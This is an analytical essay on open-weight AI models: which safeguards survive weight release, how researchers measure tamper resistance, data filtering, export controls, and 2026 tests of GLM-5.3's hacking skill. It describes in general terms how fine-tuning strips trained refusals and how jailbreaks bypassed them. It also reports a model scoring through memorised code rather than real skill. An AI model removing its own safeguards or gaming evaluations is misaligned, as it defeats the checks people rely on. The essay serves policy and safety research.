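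The same commenter thought the help would come too late. While AI still needs a skilled user, the commenter argued, corporate lawyers and government departments will get more out of it than ordinary people will, and by the time it needs no skill, it will have taken people's jobs. This assumes that AI becomes easy to use and takes people's jobs at about the same time, which may not happen. For example, a model could give a plumber excellent legal advice years before a robot can fix a boiler.

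Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), argues that companies and states would have AI representatives too, probably much stronger ones. A clever person can sometimes outwit a corporation today because the corporation also relies on human thinking, but a cheap personal model is less likely to outwit the best model money can buy. A company can also direct all its AIs towards one goal, while personal AIs would serve millions of different owners. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, but that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

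Loyal agents might also make conflict worse. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post predicted that giving everyone a representative would create coordination problems severe enough to cause war, partly because the agents would serve ruthless people as faithfully as kind ones. That prediction seems too strong, since people already hire lawyers who take their side and courts usually settle the dispute. But courts couldn't handle a million times as many lawsuits without automating too, which would give whoever controls their AI a great deal of power.

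A more hopeful reply is that "the powers that be" include competing political parties, companies and government agencies, some of which will want allies. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft, Anthropic and factions within the US government all took different positions on open weights. If several of these groups have strong AI, citizens may be able to join whichever coalition offers them the most.

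Competition gives citizens influence only if at least one of the competitors needs something from them. Two companies that can both do without workers may compete for years without raising anyone's wages, whereas a party that needs votes to govern has to offer voters something.

### When one firm owns 90% of the computing power

A hypothetical country has ten million adults and enough chips to run 100 million copies of one excellent open model. Each adult owns one copy and the chip it runs on, and a single firm owns the other 90 million chips. Chip ownership is more concentrated there than in the real world, where five competing companies own 71%, but each citizen also has far more computing power than people have today.

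Suppose that finding every serious flaw in the country's software takes nine million hours of work, which can be divided among any number of copies. The firm's copies would finish in six minutes. The citizens' copies would take 54 minutes if they all worked together, nine times as long as the firm's, but one citizen's copy working alone would take more than a thousand years, which is too long to be useful.

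The firm's advantage is much smaller on a task that is hard to divide. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which each added agent helped less than the one before when the agents were very similar, as copies of one model would be. If a citizen sues the firm over a bill, the firm's ten-thousandth copy of the model may add almost nothing to its case.

| Decision | Citizens' influence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
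| What their own copy does and who sees their data | Almost complete | The firm doesn't run it |
| The price of work that one copy can do | Strong | They can do it themselves |
| The price of work that needs millions of copies | Weak unless they cooperate | Nobody else has enough chips |
| Wages for work that AI can do | Very weak | The firm has nine copies for every adult |
| What the firm researches and builds | Weak, except through law | It doesn't need their labour or consent |
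| Taxes and laws | Strong while officials enforce them | Each adult has one vote, however many chips the firm owns |

If AI did all the work and every copy earned the same, the citizens would together receive a tenth of the country's income, whereas workers in rich countries now receive more than half. The citizens could still be richer than today if the economy had grown tenfold, but they would have much less influence over what it produced.

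The citizens' best remaining tool is the vote. They could elect a government that taxed the firm and shared the money, or made it rent out half its chips at a fixed price. The firm could use its 90 million copies to write propaganda and lobby officials, and each citizen's copy could help its owner see through some of the propaganda. If the firm refused to obey the new law, the government could send police to its data centres or cut off their electricity.

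The government could easily shut the firm down if people still ran the country's police, courts and power stations. If those services ran on the firm's chips, they would shut down too. Citizens could reduce that danger by keeping some publicly owned chips for essential services, along with people who know how to run them.

The citizens' 10% share would also shrink quickly if the firm bought all the new chips. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the citizens' share would fall to 3% after one year and below 1% after two.

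Some critics of the disempowerment argument expect people to act before it is too late. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it, and that they will have very strong incentives to respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. New technologies have often provoked organised resistance, and Jedlička expects that anticipation of advanced AI alone could cause major social conflict.

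Resistance of this kind is likely, so an unopposed decline is hard to believe. Whether resistance succeeds depends partly on timing. The token tax paper recommends that governments pass such taxes while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Similarly, a strike can stop production only if it happens before the firm can replace the workers.

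## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

Both sides of the July 2026 dispute accepted that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. Other people may still have some control. A closed model has at least eight control points, which are places in the chain from training to use where someone can apply, update or enforce a safeguard. The developer chooses the training data and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in service, the developer can filter users' prompts and the model's answers, check who its customers are, monitor what they do and ban those who break the rules. If something goes wrong, it can patch the model or withdraw it.

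What happens to each control point after release depends on whether the user runs a copy of the model or goes through a host.

| Control point | User runs a copy | User goes through a host |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Survives, but further training can add what the developer left out | Survives |
| Trained refusals | Weaken, because the user can remove them | Survive if the host leaves them in |
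| Filters on inputs and outputs | Vanish, because the user can switch them off | Pass to the host |
| Identity checks | Vanish | Pass to the host |
| Monitoring | Vanishes | Passes to the host |
| Account bans | Vanish | Pass to the host, but the user can try another |
| Patches | Weaken, because nobody has to install them | Pass to the host |
| Withdrawal | Vanishes for existing copies | One host can drop the model, but others may keep it |

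Open release therefore does not remove every control point, though it removes nearly all of them for a person who runs a copy alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, finds that open-weight models' safeguards are easier to remove, that the models' use is harder to monitor and that nobody can undo a release. It also says that nobody knows how well the proposed technical defences would work against real misuse.

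The order of 12 June 2026 shows why it matters that a developer can withdraw and patch a model. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department cited a possible jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, in this case the two Anthropic models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could keep the models offline until it had added protections. If the weights had been public, the company could have published a safer version, but anyone with the old one could have kept using it.

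Closed models' safeguards also fail. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers who had ten tries got past leading models' defences about half the time. But a closed provider can notice the attack, ban the account and fix the weakness for everyone, whereas the developer of an open model may never learn that an attack took place.

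### Why users can remove trained refusals

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when it processes trillions of tokens of text. Developers then give it a much shorter course of safety training on examples of requests it should refuse. This changes how the model responds but usually leaves the knowledge in place, so a model that refuses to explain how a nerve agent works may still contain that information.

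Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and the same training program can teach it medical vocabulary or compliance with requests it would have refused. The refusals were created by a relatively small adjustment, so another relatively small one can undo them. The holder makes this change once and keeps it, whereas someone who jailbreaks a closed model has to find a prompt that works, and that prompt may stop working when the provider updates the model.

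Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The method quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes might likewise remove protections it wanted to keep.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to train anything. They only need to download a version that others have already trained and shared. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that thousands of such versions are available on Hugging Face, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

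Refusals are still useful in open models. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them. A school that installs a model for its pupils will want them. Refusals protect people who use the model without modifying it, but do very little to stop someone who has decided to cause harm.

### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard built into a model's weights survives deliberate modification. To measure it, researchers usually fine-tune the protected model on text about the forbidden subject, test its knowledge at intervals, and record how much training it needs to do about as well as an unprotected model. They usually measure training in steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples.

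Inventors of new defences often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples or more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds that the best of the same kinds of defence last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Unlearning, further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, has done especially badly. The November update cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse it.

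The gap probably exists because inventors test their defences against attacks they have thought of, while an attacker can vary the data, the speed of training and the method. Like fine-tuning, compressing a model or merging it with another can change its behaviour. For example, refusals returned in a compressed copy of Perplexity's R1 1776. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

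The test questions can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues used a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions.

Even an accurate count of steps is a poor measure of how hard an attack would be in practice, because someone who can run 100 steps has the hardware and software to run several thousand. Casper and colleagues note that even attacks of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A better measure would be what the attacker has to spend on computing power, data and expert help, but researchers have no standard way to estimate that.

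Few developers publish any such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of language models released in 2025. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and judged the result not substantially more dangerous than existing models. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable results. Outsiders cannot check whether the two companies ran tests privately.

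### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Someone fine-tuning a model can easily revive knowledge it already has, but must teach it anything it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer could use this difference to protect an open model. A team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

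The team began with 24,453 scientific documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons, and had a language model extract a list of specialist terms from them. A program then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of those terms, about 8% of the data. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

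The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the biology test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general subjects. The team then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The filtered models resisted substantially, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had defeated circuit breaking, did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed material.

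This is the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can survive release, but 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder to get than chips. The public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make and cover knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. Collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise, and people with that expertise need the model's help less. But one group could collect the data, retrain the model and share it with everyone else. Nobody has measured how much data a real attacker would need.

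Filtering gave no protection when the model was given a document containing the answer. The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then tested the models with the relevant abstract supplied alongside each question. The filtered models did well because they could reason from the text without having been trained on the subject. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with access to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document could also read it without a model. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but it is less convincing when the task is to combine fifty papers into a plan, the sort of work people now give to AI agents. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model searches a field less well if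 it has not been trained on it.

Filtering also does little to prevent harmful behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data and sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not for behaviour such as being insulting or compliant, which a model can learn from almost any text.

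Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out than biology. Repairing software requires knowing how it fails, and the same knowledge helps an attacker. A developer could remove most virology from a general assistant and lose few customers, but removing everything relevant to hacking might make the assistant bad at programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. It matters because hacking is the ability that alarmed the US government in June.

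The experiment also used small models that were well behind the best of their size, and tested them with questions instead of practical tasks. Larger models may need stricter filtering if they can work out more from scattered hints. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect, so the effect depends on how the filtering is done. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair a model that is already public, such as Kimi K3.

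### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering forces a developer to choose between a model that helps vaccine researchers and one that can't help people make a weapon. Training a separate model for each group would avoid the choice but would be enormously expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method. The team, mostly from AE Studio with some researchers from Anthropic, trained one model with parts that its developer can remove.

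One method adds several small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology. When the training program reaches a general text, it updates the main part of the model. When it reaches a text on virology, it switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the main part only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can later remove that knowledge by deleting the module.

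The team first tried this on children's stories, with four topics assigned to modules. They scored each model by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict the same text equally well. With its module in place, the model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters, meaning it did about as well as an ordinary model after 99% of its training. On stories about deadlines, whose module the team had removed, it scored 0.61. A separate model that had never seen those stories scored 0.65, so removing the module worked about as well as filtering the training data. Neither figure is close to zero, probably because stories about deadlines have much in common with other stories.

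The researchers then trained a model with 800 million weights on general text, papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and Lisp code. Removing modules again gave results close to those of filtering, and it withstood malicious fine-tuning much better than unlearning did. They also compared models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. In larger models, removal reduced ability in the removed subjects more, with little loss elsewhere. One training run replaced five, and the developer could switch any combination of modules on or off.

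Roland and colleagues have weaker evidence on tampering than *Deep Ignorance* does. They attacked their models with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed. They also measured how well the model predicts text, so a poor score on cybersecurity papers doesn't prove that it would be bad at hacking.

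The method would let a developer openly release the main part of a model and keep the sensitive modules on its own servers for vetted customers. It would give no protection if the developer released the modules too. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) pursues the same idea for mixture-of-experts models, which, like K3, use only some of their weights for each token. It aims to move hazardous knowledge into "experts", groups of weights that a developer can remove. If this works at full size, developers will have less commercial reason to avoid filtering, because they could still sell the sensitive abilities to people with a legitimate use for them.

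### Download sites and hosts

Most people get open models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which can remove a model. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. The thousands of versions without refusals suggest that the sites don't often remove models just for lacking refusals. Many people want such models for fiction or security research, or to avoid being lectured, so removing them all would also annoy many harmless users.

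Sites that host models also have trouble identifying them. According to Casper and colleagues, Hugging Face would have to make millions of comparisons to work out which models descend from which. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights, but fine-tuning or compression may erase it.

A company that hosts an open model has most of the controls a closed provider has. It can filter requests, keep records, check customers' identities and close accounts. Buytaert argues on dri.es that responsibility should follow from this kind of control, because whoever has it could still have changed the outcome. The developer may also keep some influence over hosts. Moonshot, for example, could require certain filters in its contracts with K3's large hosts.

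Users can easily avoid hosts' rules if even one host has none. The rules work best when the model is so large that only a few companies can host it.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls are laws that let a government stop certain goods, software or knowledge from going abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. A published file is a poor chokepoint because anyone abroad can already download it.

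In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The Trump administration is not enforcing those controls, the policy analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk.

The June order worked because Fable and Mythos ran on servers Anthropic controlled, so the government could send a letter to one company. But its legal basis was doubtful. According to Lawfare, it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the government probably couldn't have relied on a listed category for model weights instead, because the Biden-era rule was to create that category. The government might face the same doubts if it ordered an American host to stop serving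 K3 to foreigners, though it could at least identify the host.

Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Limits on chip sales make it harder for Chinese developers to train the next open model, and for anyone in a restricted country to run a very large one. The Hudson Institute calls computing power China's main chokepoint in AI, but criticizes US policy and enforcement for drifting. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies lawfully buy large numbers of advanced AI chips and get around the controls by renting others through the cloud. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that the US government reopened a route for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, while members of Congress discussed limits on remote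 access.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers, including controls on access to running models. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* also argues that the debate gives too much weight to chips and too little to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring. Both are right about individual misuse, because chip controls target countries and do nothing about a criminal who rents a server in a country where the chips are legal. A rule that made cloud companies verify large customers could reach that person.

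Such a rule would also have limits. A cloud company that rents out a bare machine usually knows who is paying but not what the customer's model is writing. If governments required the company to inspect that output, a hospital that rents a server to keep its patients' records private would lose much of that privacy. Identity checks intrude far less on honest customers than inspection does, but they mostly help investigators after the misuse has happened.

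### Suppliers of dangerous materials and laws on users

Even with a model's help, someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence may have to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can screen the order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, and this works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, a modified copy of K3 or a textbook. Özcan and colleagues want governments to require more rigorous screening for this reason. Bengio and colleagues list screening among the measures that could reduce the risk, but warn that there is little evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-assisted threats.

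Other harms do not require such a supplier. A hacker needs only a computer and a target, so only the target's own defenses remain: prompt software fixes, backups and logins that require more than a password. A person who makes fake sexual images of a classmate needs even less. Control points in the physical world are therefore strongest against biological and chemical weapons. Data filtering also works best against these weapons, and the two measures support each other, but neither works as well against hacking.

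The law still applies to the user. Fraud is a crime whichever model writes the emails, and the threat of prison deters some people whom no filter could stop. It is less likely to deter people who live abroad or expect to stay anonymous, and punishment comes too late to help the victims of a very large attack. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain who should be held accountable if a developer publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals and a third person uses it to commit a crime.

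Lawmakers can also regulate the developer before release, while it still holds the only copy of the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but would require their developers, like those of closed models, to reduce risks to acceptable levels. Such a requirement would reach only developers the government can punish, and most of the strongest open models come from China.

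### A laptop model and a data-centre model

Suppose a man wants help with a serious crime and has downloaded the small Qwen model that Raffel runs on his MacBook. He can use it offline, so no host sees his questions. He already owns the chip it runs on, so cloud rules and chip controls don't affect him. If the model refuses, he can replace it with a version that doesn't. The remaining obstacles are whatever the developer left out of the training data, the model's lack of ability, the suppliers he needs and his fear of the police.

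Now suppose he needs Kimi K3.1 Pro. If he uses a host, the host can filter his requests and report him. If he rents a server with eight B300 chips, he will pay roughly $700 to $2,100 a day at late-2026 prices, and the cloud company will have a record of the payment. If he buys one, he needs more than half a million pounds, a dealer willing to sell and a site with enough power to run it. Each option involves a business that a court can act against, at least in countries where courts are willing to do so.

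A model's size protects its refusals much less. The computing needed for fine-tuning grows roughly with the number of weights a model uses for each token, which is 104 billion for K3 and 6.9 billion for the *Deep Ignorance* models. Repeating that study's whole attack on K3 would therefore take about 15 times as much computing, or more than $1,000 of chip time. Only one group has to pay this, because it can publish the altered model. But everyone who uses the altered model still has to run it somewhere, so the control points that depend on hardware apply to each user.

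These control points make users of large models more visible, but don't prevent access to the models. A criminal gang can afford a day's rental and may pay through a front company, and a foreign intelligence service has its own machines. The controls mainly affect people with little money or organisation, who are also the most likely to gain from a model's expertise.

The advantage of size also fades, as Raffel's laptop model shows. If small models keep improving at their recent pace, within a few years a laptop will be able to run a model that does much of what K3 does now, and hosts and cloud companies will have no control over how it is used. Small models can store fewer rare facts, so they may lag longest in specialist fields such as virology.

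Distillation could shorten that delay, because someone with a copy of a large open model can use it to train a small one on one narrow subject. A developer that releases a large model without filtering its training data, and relies on hosts to block dangerous requests, therefore also gives people the means to train small models that run on laptops, where no host can block requests.

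## Whether open release adds harm or strengthens defence

A criminal who downloads a model and removes its refusals may gain very little if a search engine or another model would have helped him just as much. What matters is the marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

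1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much open models add, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They compared seven earlier studies of misuse with this list and found six incomplete. One showed that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. The incomplete studies could still be right about the danger, but they didn't show that open models had increased it.

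Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for decades, defenders could run the same models on their own code, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding this way with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could then run the adapted model on a phone or laptop.

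The conclusion about software relied on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both were reasonable in early 2024, but they need rechecking now that models can build working attacks.

### Choosing what to compare with

An open release can look dangerous or harmless depending on what it is compared with. A model that plans a complicated attack adds a lot to what a search engine offers, but much less if criminals can already trick a closed model into doing the same work. The added harm therefore depends on how well closed providers' safeguards work in practice.

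Comparing a new open model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in risk over several releases. If each release makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than before, the attack is more than twice as likely to succeed after eight releases, even though each increase looks small. A developer can avoid this by also comparing the model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

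Even a perfect estimate of marginal risk would not settle whether to publish a model, because it leaves out the benefits. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing the concentration of power, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). There is no obvious way to weigh that benefit against a number of extra cyberattacks.

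### Sexual images made with open models

The best-documented harm from open release comes from image models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under UK law. The people making them mostly used open image models, which they could run offline where no company would see the requests.

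Adults are targets too. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open image models, each adapted to depict an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many of the variants had descriptions that made clear they were meant for generating sexual images, though not every download led to one.

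People made such images before open models existed. Kapoor and colleagues mention an older program on the messaging service Telegram that produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Closed services have also failed to prevent them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the closed model built into the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026. Its owner restricted the feature after several governments objected, but nobody can restrict an image model that other people already run on their own computers.

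This is therefore a real marginal harm, but it has little bearing on whether Moonshot should publish Kimi K3. The models that cause it are small and several years old, and restricting large language models would not remove them.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they weren't a new kind of attack, and the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

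The timing fits the theory that open models made the difference, since Moonshot published K3 in late July and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 at the end of August. But closed models were also improving that summer, and a gang without an open model could have bought resold access to a closed one. The public evidence does little to distinguish between these explanations. It supports the claim that open models contributed, but doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without them.

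Better evidence will be hard to get, because the victim of an attack sees what the attacker did but usually not which model the attacker used. Closed providers have records of how their models are used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, which it knew because the group had used Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no provider would have had a record of it.

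Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against the prediction of an immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that criminals weren't using the model. Lambert also wrote before most of the autumn's reports came out.

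### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but gave only selected partners access for the first two weeks, while it finished security assessments and strengthened the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.ai then released the model's 320 billion weights under the permissive MIT licence. At eight bits each, they fit on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Renting that server costs about $16 an hour at the price Hyperstack charged for K3.

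Anthropic published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The assessment compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) presents the results alongside those of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate tests by the security firm Irregular, which has also tested closed models for American labs.

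| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Build a complete attack from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Take full control of an open-source program | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
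| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |
| Irregular | Carry out a simulated attack with several stages | 3 of 13 scenarios completed at least once | Best result Irregular had recorded for an open model |

Anthropic's figures make GLM-5.3 look nearly equal to the best American models, while CAISI's put it well behind. Both can be right because their methods differed. Anthropic counted only complete attacks in single attempts, whereas CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model from April, while CAISI compared it with the best US scores. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind overall, which is close to the age of Mythos Preview.

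Anthropic's researchers also tested the model on more realistic work. One of them ran it on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them and could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

The model's refusals gave little protection. Anthropic tested three simple ways to bypass them in simulated attacks, and each method worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The least effective method needed no access to the weights, but it failed against Claude. Removing the refusals permanently cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and it estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. The released model refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios, so Irregular didn't need to remove anything.

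Some of these scores may overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do against unfamiliar software. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model would not have this advantage with a company's private code, though a great deal of important software is open-source.

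Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, since it sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Its report says that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" and, as Vonk points out, does not mention the two-week delay. Lawfare also relays a claim that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months. The claim came from a source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban.

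However, sources other than Anthropic also support the central finding. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The release clearly gave people more cyber capability than earlier open models did, and more than an ordinary customer can get from Claude. Nobody has measured how much it added to what criminals could already buy from resellers.

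### OpenAI's test of its own open model

OpenAI ran the most thorough published test by a developer deciding whether to release its own weights (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-equipped attacker could. They trained one version with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and another to solve hacking puzzles in a programming environment.

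Both versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk in either field. gpt-oss may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

Releasing gpt-oss could have added risk even though it was less capable than o3, because people who used o3 had to get past OpenAI's filters and monitoring, while a modified copy of gpt-oss has neither. The comparison with other open models is more informative than the one with o3, because an attacker could already have modified those models in the same way.

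A test before release also covers only the training methods that exist at the time. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *s1* that 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach an open model from the previous year to reason at length and solve much harder mathematics problems. The model's developer could not have tested for that when it published the weights. Someone might find a cheap way to make gpt-oss more capable long after OpenAI tested it.

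OpenAI's interest was the opposite of Anthropic's, because it wanted to release a model and a finding of high risk would have been a reason not to. Its position looked different a year later, when, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open models whose hacking skills are near the best available. Both companies' studies are useful because the companies disclose what they did, but governments would learn more if the same outside body tested every leading model before release.

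### Whether defenders gain more in software

The companies that signed the July letter argued that open models help defenders keep up with attackers. A small company can use one to search its own code for flaws without sending that code to anyone. Z.ai released a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3 for this purpose, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

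Z.ai's own test results fit that argument fairly well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into attacks. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, but attackers must also exploit them. Defenders also have the source code and can search it before they publish a program.

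Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after they come out. If attackers need 20 days to turn an update into an attack on the flaw it repairs, the hospital is exposed for ten days. If an AI does that work in eight hours, the hospital is exposed for almost all 30. In Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

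A closed developer can reduce this problem by giving defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became widely available. Open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, which AISI treats as time to prepare. But someone has to choose who gets early access, and a hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small program is unlikely to be chosen first.

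In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thinks the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. He worries that criminals can use open models to find new flaws "in the shadows" and to run long scams with little human supervision. It is hard to dispute his practical point that defenders will have to deal with attackers who have GLM-5.3 for as long as anyone keeps a copy, whatever governments decide about its successors.

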